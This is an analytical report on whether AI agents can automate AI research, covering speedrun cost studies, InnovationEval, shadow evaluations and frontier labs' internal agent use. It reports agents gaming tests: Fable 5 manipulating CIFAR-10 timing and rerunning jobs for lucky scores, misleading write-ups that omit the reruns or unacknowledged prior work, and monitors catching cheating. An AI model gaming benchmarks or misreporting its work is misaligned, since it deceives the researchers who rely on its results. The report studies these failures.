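To measure the cost, METR ran agents on the speedrun itself. Its July 2026 study, *Expenditure Horizon*, compares two curves. One shows how much faster the training program gets as spending on human experts rises. The other shows the same for spending on an agent, including model fees and the chip time for its experiments. Agents have tended to achieve larger speedups than experts on a small budget, but their curve flattens sooner. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two curves cross.

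On NanoGPT, METR treats the human curve as a straight line on which each $2,500 buys a 1% improvement. The curves have the same height where they cross, so

improvement at the horizon (in %) = horizon ÷ $2,500

A horizon of $3,000 therefore means an improvement of about 1.2%, or roughly one second off an 85-second training run. An expert would have achieved the same improvement for $3,000, or 20 hours of work at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour.

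An agent that never gets ahead of the experts has a horizon of zero. If experts never overtake an agent, the measure stops working because the curves never cross. METR adds that if experts never overtook agents in any part of frontier AI research, this would meet many existing definitions of automated AI research.

### What an expert's 1% costs

METR based its figure of $2,500 on two estimates. For the first, it asked two prolific contributors how long six of their records had taken. They recalled about 140 hours in total for a combined speed-up of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. For the second, METR had a language model read the code and discussion behind every record and estimate the effort. This gave 10 hours per 1%, but the model's estimates tended to be too low. For example, it estimated around 7 hours for a short patch that its author remembered taking 40. After correcting for this,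 METR got about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400, which it rounded up to $2,500.

The interviews show why a small change can take so long. One contributor spent about 20 hours examining the model's behaviour and trying ideas that failed, then needed only three to five hours of tuning once he had a good one. One of the two contributors said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and each had spent just $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records.

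The true cost is probably higher. METR's figure leaves out the time one of the two spent thinking and talking about the speedrun in general, which he estimated at around 500 hours over 18 records. That is about 28 hours per record, more than the 24 hours of direct work that the six records took on average. The figure also leaves out the work of researchers elsewhere whose papers inspired some of the records.

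### Six agents start from record 78

METR started six models from record 78, a program from March 2026 that trains in 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips, five days and about $10,000 to spend.

Timings vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will partly be picking lucky ones. To correct for this, METR timed the promising programs again, more than 40 times each. GPT-5's and Opus 4.1's gains turned out to be noise, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. By the end of its run, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's rate for experts, they would have made it about 4% faster with the same $10,000.

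Most of Opus 4.8's gain came from cutting the schedule from 1,450 steps to 1,390 and giving more steps to the last stage of training, in which the model reads longer passages. GPT-5.5 measured how long each step took, then rewrote the part of the program that feeds in data. The speedrun's maintainer liked this change best, and people often submit improvements like it.

Other changes worked only because the agents knew the exact target loss. GPT-5.5, for instance, stopped training part of the network as soon as the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer would accept roughly 70% of the two agents' ideas, but those ideas gave only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only the acceptable ideas, the improvements were around 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5. The maintainer also described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs" that would be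 less useful for other models. A lab that wants techniques for its next large model would presumably value these changes less than the percentages suggest.

### How firm the horizons are

The horizons depend heavily on the price of human work. METR recalculated them at a lower and a higher price, and dividing each horizon by the price gives the improvement at the crossing point:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain |
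|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

If experts cost four times what METR assumes, the horizons grow about fourfold, but the improvements hardly change because the agents' curves are almost flat by that point. If experts cost much less, the agents fall behind almost immediately. Since METR probably underestimates what experts cost, the improvement of about 1% is more reliable than any of the dollar figures.

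The scaffold was also wasteful because it kept all 32 chips available to agents throughout, and experiments took 70 to 90% of most budgets. METR expects a better scaffold would make the same gains cheaper but not much larger. METR also left chip costs out of the human curve, which biases the comparison somewhat against the agents, though people spent little on chips.

Memory could bias the results the other way. In earlier trials that started from record 12, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named techniques from later records. METR discarded those trials. None of the models knew of any records after number 78 when asked, so they probably found their improvements themselves. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on the speedrun, and such training would make an agent perform better here than on an unfamiliar problem.

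In early versions of the task, agents tried to get around the rules, so METR moved the timer and the final check into files the agents couldn't edit.

### Why a second run gains less

Even if $1,000 spent on an agent buys more improvement than $1,000 spent on a person, a team can't just keep running the agent. Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, explain why by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent picks more apples per dollar than people do, but it can reach only those below a certain height, while people can reach them all.

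Let λ be the share of apples within the agent's reach, H and A the money spent on humans and agents, and r and s the rates at which they find apples. The share still on the tree is

λ e^(−rH − sA) + (1 − λ) e^(−rH)

The first part counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose an agent can reach 30% of the apples on a tree, and each run picks 80% of the reachable apples that remain. The first run picks 24% of all the apples and the second picks 4.8%. More runs of the same agent can't take the total above 30%, though a better agent could reach higher apples.

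The formula also shows when to stop paying for the agent. Another dollar spent on people brings in r times the number of apples left, while another dollar spent on the agent brings in s times the number of low apples left. If the agent finds apples ten times as fast per dollar, and 30% of the apples were low to begin with, the money is better spent on people once about a quarter of the low apples remain. People then improve the program at the same proportional rate as before. Each new agent therefore gives a single jump in progress, whereas a tool that made every researcher faster would permanently raise the rate of progress.

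A team without experts gets only the jump. The jump would help the team reach a fixed level of capability sooner but would not bring it closer to parity with the leaders, because they can use the same agent.

The evidence that agents hit a hard ceiling is mixed. RE-Bench showed the same pattern of agents leading early and falling behind later. On NanoGPT, however, the newer models kept gaining a similar amount each time their spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars. That is slow progress, but the agents had not clearly run out of improvements they could find. Cunningham and Shetty also leave out that, in practice, a human discovery can bring new improvements within an agent's reach, and that researchers use agents as assistants as well as running them alone.

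They expect agents to find a larger share of the possible improvements in some kinds of work than in others. In pre-training, testing whether a change works at full scale can require a long and expensive run, so they expect agents to find fewer of the improvements there. Trying a new prompt or scaffold is quick, so agents should do better at that. The speedrun is a pre-training task with most of the delay removed, so it probably overstates how well agents would do at full-scale pre-training.

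### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known example of an agent improving an expert's work comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. He had spent months tuning a program that trains a model the size of GPT-2, and in March 2026 he gave it to an agent running autoresearch, the greedy loop described earlier. Each trial trained the model for about five minutes on one H100. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the agent tried about 700 changes in roughly two days and kept about 20, which together cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's level by around 11%.

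The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes a single night in which the agent found small, interacting adjustments that Karpathy had overlooked. Running 700 five-minute trials on one chip would take about 58 hours, so the 11% must come from the longer run.

The changes were modest. The agent adjusted constants in the optimizer and added a multiplier to part of the attention mechanism. It also changed the random seed, which can improve a score by luck. Karpathy says all the adjustments were real, but he doesn't call them novel research. He also found the agent hesitant with open-ended ideas.

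Autoresearch's 11% gain and Opus 4.8's 1.5% gain came from very different starting points. Autoresearch began with a program that one person had tuned by hand, while Record 78 already contained almost two years of work by dozens of people and some by agents. In the apple-picking model, this means Karpathy's program had more easy improvements left.

Karpathy concludes that researchers should take themselves out of the loop wherever results are easy to measure, though The Decoder also quotes him as saying that anything "softer" goes worse. His experiment is good evidence that an agent can take over tuning, even from a leading expert. It is weaker evidence of what an agent could do for a team without such an expert, because Karpathy had already built a working program and chosen what to measure.

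### A new technique on CIFAR-10, and new ways to cheat

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The goal of its speedrun is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on a single A100, an older AI chip. In a 2026 test, Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five attempts to beat the record of 1.98 seconds. They had no internet access and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

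Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the record. The testers then gave them an older program, which officially takes 2.59 seconds, and both made it about 23% faster, as timed in the test. Most of the speedup came from making fewer passes through the training images. It partly reversed the testers' own change, because they had lengthened training beforehand so that the program would reliably reach 94% accuracy.

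Fable 5 beat the record with a different approach. It began training on images shrunk from 32 to 24 pixels a side, moved to 28 after a few passes, and used full size only at the end. This made the early steps much faster, and the extra steps needed to make up for the lost detail took less time than the smaller images saved. Over 200 repeat runs, the program averaged 1.828 seconds, 7.6% faster than the record.

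Training on small images first is a common technique in contests with larger photographs, but nobody had published it for this one. Fable 5 therefore borrowed a known idea from a related problem, as people did in many of the NanoGPT records. The other two models also considered it. Opus 4.8 listed the idea, then wrongly recalled that the older program already did something similar, and never tried it. Only Fable 5 tested it, using some form of it in four of its five attempts. This suggests that part of the gap between tuning and deeper work comes from whether a model tests its ideas.

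Fable 5 also cheated more than the other two, and more cleverly. It moved preparation out of the timed part of the program. It left the chip idle for 60 seconds before timing began, because a cooler chip runs slightly faster. In other attempts, it kept resubmitting nearly identical programs in the hope of being assigned a faster machine. Its best program was 22% faster than the record according to the test's timer, almost three times the true gain.

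Much of this began after Fable 5 had declared its work finished and an automatic message told it to keep improving. In its notes, it used the word "genuine" only for real speed-ups, so it could apparently tell which speed-ups were real. In one of its final reports, it also claimed credit for techniques that were already in its starting program.

The testers found all this by auditing the code and timing it again. A team without that skill might have believed the 22% and built on it. The testers could also check the result by repeating a two-second training run 200 times, while a team training a large model might get only one full run.

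### People working with agents, and newer models

The July study compared people against agents working alone. Most teams would combine the two, and an expert with a good agent might do better than either. METR would ideally compare people with and without AI help on the same problem, but says such an experiment is hard to organise.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot from November that randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Since everyone had an agent, the pilot measures the benefit of a better agent and can't show how much either agent adds to an expert working alone.

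The July horizons are also getting old. METR did not report one for Fable 5, and its research list from early December 2026 has no second study of expenditure horizons. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The best agents at the end of 2026 would therefore probably have horizons above $3,300 if they started from the same record. A new test that started from the latest record might not show horizons that high, because each improvement an agent adds to the public program leaves less for the next agent to find.

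## Tests of whether agents can carry out open-ended AI research

A speedrun gives an agent a working program, a fixed goal and a clock that shows whether each change helped. In open-ended research, the agent has to choose an idea, design an experiment to test it and judge whether the result means anything. These decisions call for research taste, and a program can't easily score them.

Some developers have tested agents by submitting agent-written papers to conferences for peer review. In 2025 the developers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three of its papers to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But reviewers are inconsistent, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A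 developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

Two newer tests set a stricter standard. Epoch AI's InnovationEval compares an agent's improvement with one that human researchers achieved. Kirgis and colleagues ask researchers who have spent months on a question to grade an agent's answer to it.

### The technique that agents had to rediscover

In October, Owen and Bye (2026) published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which gives early results from InnovationEval. They asked agents to invent a post-training technique that beats a strong existing one, and compared the gain with that from a technique in a recent paper the models had never seen. A small team would face much the same problem if it tried to match a model whose developers had kept a technique secret.

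The paper, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026), introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a question several times, and each attempt gets a single score, such as whether a program passed its tests. A common method called GRPO then assigns every token in an attempt the same credit, positive or negative, equal to the attempt's score minus the group's average. If every attempt fails, the difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

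SDPO also uses the reasons for a failure. After the model has answered, it receives feedback, such as an error message or a correct answer from another attempt. With the feedback in view, the same model goes back over its original answer and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token. Training moves the model towards these revised probabilities. The signal for each token is

log (probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

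In one example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is that it should leave out n. Given this feedback, the model still rates most of its answer as likely, but it now rates the few tokens that caused the mistake as unlikely. If the probability of one of those tokens fell from 60% to 6%, its signal would be about −2.3, while a token whose probability stayed the same would get a signal of zero. The model learns which part of its answer to change without help from a stronger model.

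SDPO averaged 70.2% accuracy on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for an improved version of GRPO. On programming problems that came with error messages, it reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2%.

### How close the agents came

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one hour on one chip). On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method also slowed training, and at similar training times, the part of it that followed the rules achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods it had access to. Fable 5's method achieved no gain.

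Fable 5's result may understate what Anthropic's models could do. Kirgis and colleagues report that they tested an older model because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in Epoch AI's runs, they could explain part of the failure.

Both agents nevertheless reported success. When their ideas stopped working, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up mentioned these repeats only in passing and only for some of the measurements, while Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups described the agents' methods at length, although the methods had little effect, and barely mentioned the earlier work on which they were based.

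### When the agents already knew the method

Owen and Bye also tested two later models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its write-up, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate run, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. All three models fell short of the published result.

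A lack of ideas therefore can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues gave every model they tested high marks for execution, but they measured whether an idea became a program that ran correctly, and a correct program can still train a model badly. Hübotter and colleagues needed two extra changes to keep SDPO stable, one of which makes the target probabilities shift more slowly than the model in training. They also searched for the best settings. An engineer who leaves out such details may get poor scores and blame the idea, and Fable 5.1 may have made this mistake. Fable 5 had the paper, so it more likely struggled with tuning and diagnosis.

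A small team aiming at a fixed level mostly needs to make published methods work. For such a team, the agents' failure when given the paper is more worrying than their failure to invent SDPO. However, the test was harsher than the team's real situation in one respect, because the team could download the code that Hübotter and colleagues have published and the agents could not. The task also required something new, so the models that remembered SDPO had a reason not to copy it outright. Separately, Kirgis and colleagues found that agents reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago.

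All of InnovationEval's results so far are based on one target paper, and a technique that was easier to find or tune might give very different percentages. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) used a similar design with five conference papers. It removed each paper's method, kept the data, tests and older methods, and divided the work into 39 smaller tasks. But any test built on public papers becomes less useful as new models learn the answers, which happened to Epoch AI's test within months.

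### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues avoided this by using papers that were not yet public. In their "shadow evaluations", an agent works on a paper's main question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission.

The agents worked on two research questions. The first was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and had six days, $3,000 for model fees and further credit for chips.

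The agents did all the engineering themselves, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. People had to fix only one fault, a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to their own early ones, but had tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on tables gave up on all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no signal inside the model could be useful. Viet Nguyen, one of the researchers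 behind the original question, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so more money would probably not have helped. They asked other models to review their drafts, and those models found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never went back to look for a better idea. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or were unable to abandon an early conclusion.

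A second attempt at the table question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, failed in similar ways. Sol did find a real dataset to test on, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, leaving little for a proper test of the best one.

The agents were more honest in this study than in InnovationEval. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped appealing claims when the evidence turned against them. Sol tried to get high scores by luck in InnovationEval but reported a negative result in this study. One possible reason is that the goal in InnovationEval was a higher score, while a research paper can report that something didn't work.

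Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an agent had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, two of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI. But the low scores don't depend much on taste. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

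Newer models may do better, but there is little sign yet that they can work without supervision. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes people as still central to the company's research.

### Research with a clear test of success

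Agents have done much better on research questions that come with good tests. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and submitted the model to a separate program for evaluation. The agents shared their results and could build on one another's code. They chose their own methods, but people had defined the failure, picked the tests and set the rules.

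The scoring made it hard to succeed by accident. Each failure had three to five public benchmarks, and for each one the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark. The program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. A further benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether the improvement carried over.

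The agents' chosen methods worked for all ten failures, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents mostly relied on known techniques. To stop models from giving in to users, for example, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers, which builds on published work. Agents made the same sort of progress in the speedruns. This suggests that a small team could hand over a good deal of post-training research to agents when someone has already built suitable tests.

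In an early trial closer to a frontier lab's work, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the unfinished version had already had some alignment training. Sonnet 5 had also used the same audit to guide its work, so the gap might be larger on a different audit.

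### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours per idea. The agents beat the best human method on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour per agent in model fees, five agents would cost around $130 for that time, not counting chips. One researcher working the full eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

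Anthropic's researchers don't treat the agents' and people's scores as a direct comparison, because the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try something, see its score and try again. The agents' best method was also the best of about 150, so its score probably includes some luck. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's other abilities too much to count, which left the agents little to beat. A person who could have run even one trial might have noticed and corrected the damage.

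In a second experiment, 30 runs began from a researcher's idea and another 30 let the agent choose its own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, so an expert's suggestion of where to start did not measurably improve results on these problems. The agents still depended on experts for the tests, and when Chen and colleagues let them improve the score on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

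### Telling a real gain from luck

The misleading write-ups in InnovationEval and Fable 5's inflated speedrun timings both matter for the talent barrier because someone has to notice that they are wrong. Epoch AI's staff read the transcripts and excluded the lucky runs, which a team without experts might not have known to do.

A little statistics shows how easily luck can pass for a gain. Suppose a method is useless, and repeated runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of k runs will then beat the true score by about

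2 × m(k) points

where m(k) is the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 runs, m is about 1.87, so the useless method appears to gain 3.7 points. The 2 points are an invented figure, but SDPO's real advantage over GRPO on science questions and tool use was 3.6 points.

The remedy, as in METR's speedrun study, is to rerun the chosen version several times, which doesn't take much skill. But a team that can afford only one full-size run has to do the reruns as small trials, and then know which of the tr
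ial results hold at full size.

Repeating an experiment also doesn't fix errors in its design. If the agent working on tables had rerun its experiments on the same artificial data, it would have got the same negative results and become more confident in a conclusion that didn't follow. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that when research is hard to supervise, automated work can look convincing while containing serious errors like this that neither people nor agents spot. The paper is about research on making AI systems safe, where false confidence could be dangerous. For a team training a model, the more immediate problem is wasted compute.

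An agent's false claims about performance would hurt a small team. But if the agent presents an old technique as its own invention, a team that only wants a working model loses nothing, as long as the technique works.

### Whether agents can do the checking

If other agents can reliably check the work, a team without experts might be able to buy the judgment it lacks as well as the research.

The evidence is strongest for checks that use a record of the agent's work. In the Anthropic study, one automatic monitor read each method's code before training, and another compared the code with the agent's description of it. A later check of all 1,601 attempts flagged 39 for cheating. Most were repeated runs of an unchanged model, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method ranked in the top three among methods for the same failure, and none became a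 reported result. These counts don't measure how much cheating the monitors missed, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misreported results, and the main agent caught all five. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a project in which 936 agents each led a study, many of them on AI itself. Reviewers that ran the code and checked the data found flaws that AI reviewers reading only the text had missed. A team could require this kind of review without understanding the research.

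Automatic judgments of quality are less reliable. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had nine AI systems work on 15 open problems in the natural sciences, and used GPT-6 Astra to judge the 135 resulting papers. Astra failed about 114 of them on scientific integrity, mostly for describing work that the systems hadn't done. Scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality in only about two thirds of cases. Astra passed 11 of its own 15 papers, more than for any other system, which may reflect better work or a bias towards its own.

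In the AI reviews that Kirgis and colleagues collected, the agents' own reviewer was right not to accept any draft in fifteen rounds. But it usually rated the papers a "weak reject" when the experts thought they were far worse, and it listed fatal problems among many minor ones. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight. A team without experts would get the same mixture of advice and would have to work out which criticisms mattered.

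It is also unclear whether the reviewer recognised bad research or would reject any paper, because both papers deserved rejection. A better test would give the same reviewer a mix of strong and weak papers that experts had already judged, and see whether it could tell them apart.

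## What frontier labs report about their own use of agents

Frontier labs can make good use of agents that are often wrong, because experts there review what the agents produce. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how their staff use agents. The figures cover real work on frontier models, including the large clusters and private methods that benchmarks leave out. But both companies sell the agents they describe, and most of the figures come from records that only they can see.

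### How OpenAI counts a success

Most tasks that researchers give to agents don't end with a score, so OpenAI had to estimate how often the agents succeed. For its September 2026 report, it had another AI agent classify the outcomes, using only tasks for which it could establish what had happened. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would have taken, which is also an estimate. In November, OpenAI published new rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

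| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models may not explain all of this rise. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each. The overall success rate is 52%. If researchers learn to delegate four of the easier tasks for every harder one, the rate rises to 68%, although the agents are no better. The rise could also understate the agents' improvement, because OpenAI found that researchers were giving them more complex work over time.

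The September method also dropped every task with an uncertain outcome. It is usually clear whether a program runs, but often unclear whether an experiment was worth running. The rates therefore probably reflect execution much more than research taste.

Even so, these success rates are far lower than benchmarks would suggest. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of its 16-hour tasks, while OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they get at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google, which has published a similar chart.

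Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the field may do the same task up to ten times as fast. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might therefore count as a much longer one on METR's scale. But Naam puts the gap at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, so this can't explain all of it.

### The automated research intern

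In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

Human direction is an important part of that definition. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. By October, agents could finish about a third of tasks of that length alone. An intern working on a task of several days therefore needs a supervisor who can define the task and recognise when the agent has gone wrong. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would also work under human supervision.

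### Success at different stages of training

OpenAI also estimated how often agents succeed at different kinds of work. The table adds two of these success rates, for technical questions and for environments, from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
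| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Monitoring a training run is partly routine. The K2 Team used an ordinary program to check the loss every 30 minutes. But a team could not leave a run to an agent that succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks. If failures are independent, its chance of completing ten in a row is 0.79¹⁰, or about 9%.

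Some apparent successes could also have serious faults. An agent monitoring the first two days of SmolLM3's flawed training run would have reported healthy readings, and a classifier would probably have marked the task as a success.

Launching goes wrong more often, because that is when new code first runs on a particular cluster. SmolLM3's first launch, for example, ran into trouble. When an agent fails to launch a run at OpenAI, a researcher can take over. A team without such a researcher would have to keep paying for the chips while the agent kept trying.

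Environments are the tasks and automatic scoring used to train a model with reinforcement learning or to test it. Most benchmarks and speedruns give agents ready-made environments, so agents would probably do worse if they had to build their own.

Inference and serving code runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users. Reinforcement learning needs this code too, because the model has to produce many attempts for the training program to score. A small team could use public software for much of this work. OpenAI's systems are probably larger and less standard, so the 25% may understate how well agents would do on a simpler set-up.

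OpenAI also reports that its researchers ask one another for help less often. Several teams held office hours for people whose experiments were failing, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel where the questions moved. This is some of the best evidence that agents can replace an expert's help, including the know-how people usually pick up from colleagues. However, OpenAI's agents can presumably read the company's code and internal documents, which may already contain many of the answers. An outside team using the same model would not have those documents.

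### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI asked staff in its research division how much of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, how much of its compute they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of headcount and 30% of compute. According to the iXBT article, 101 people responded.

These answers imply a rough estimate of uplift. Suppose a team with agents would be exactly as good as the full team without them after losing a share f of its people. If all the members are equally productive, each one who remains does the work of

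1 / (1 − f)

people without agents. With f at 40%, this is about 1.7, so six people with agents match ten without. The same sum for compute gives about 1.4.

The estimate is probably too high if respondents imagined losing their least productive colleagues. The question was also hypothetical, and a team might not feel the loss of its most experienced people within three months. Taken at face value, the answers support the view that agents multiply researchers' output without replacing their expertise, because the median respondent would give up four colleagues in ten but not five, and the remaining six would still be OpenAI researchers.

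A smaller survey bears more directly on replacement. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. If their preference reflects the quality of the work, agents are now better assistants than mid-career engineers, and a small team could hire fewer engineers. The team would still need someone like the 28 researchers to decide what the agents should do. Researchers may also prefer an agent for reasons that don't improve the finished model, such as getting an answer at any hour.

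### Who supplied the ideas

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two of its models came from. Infobae reports that pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship from September. AI models had only helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, pre-training researchers described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had supplied key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

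These accounts depend on memory, and people may remember their own part in a conversation better than the agent's. But OpenAI's usage records are consistent with them. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced between January and August. Researchers also complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that people had to review closely before using it at scale. One pre-training researcher claimed to be better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

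A team aiming at a fixed level can borrow its main ideas, so the suggestion that made someone else's idea work may matter more to it than the number of original ideas. But one successful suggestion to an expert at OpenAI is weak evidence that agents could now get a published method working on their own, which they failed to do with SDPO. A team aiming at parity also needs new ideas, and OpenAI says these still come mostly from its own people.

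### What it costs to work this way

OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at the list prices outside customers pay. In mid-August, the median researcher used just over $600 worth a day. By October, the median had risen to $2,400 a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, a short analysis by Emberson for Epoch AI, fits a trend to this growth.

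The October median of $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 per person over 250 working days, more than half of the roughly $1 million that Epoch AI gives as typical annual pay at a frontier lab. OpenAI's real cost is presumably lower because it runs its own models, but an outside team would pay closer to the list price. For a team of ten, usage at this rate would come to about $6 million a year, enough to pay six frontier-lab researchers. Using agents this heavily therefore replaces some of the need for skill with a need for money.

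Heavy use of AI tools doesn't prove that people get much more done. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much text with AI tools in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase was 13-fold for the median employee in a legal role, who is unlikely to have done 13 times as much work.

At OpenAI, agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October, up from about half a day in May. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times, which leaves less time to check each one. Experiments per person reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its compute had grown significantly since 2025, so agents can't be the only cause of the increase.

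Progress in the models themselves has been far steadier. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, the scores of the best models it tracks have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI's models score higher on the company's version of the index than on the original, so even this small difference may not be real.

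### Code that Claude writes and work that it leads

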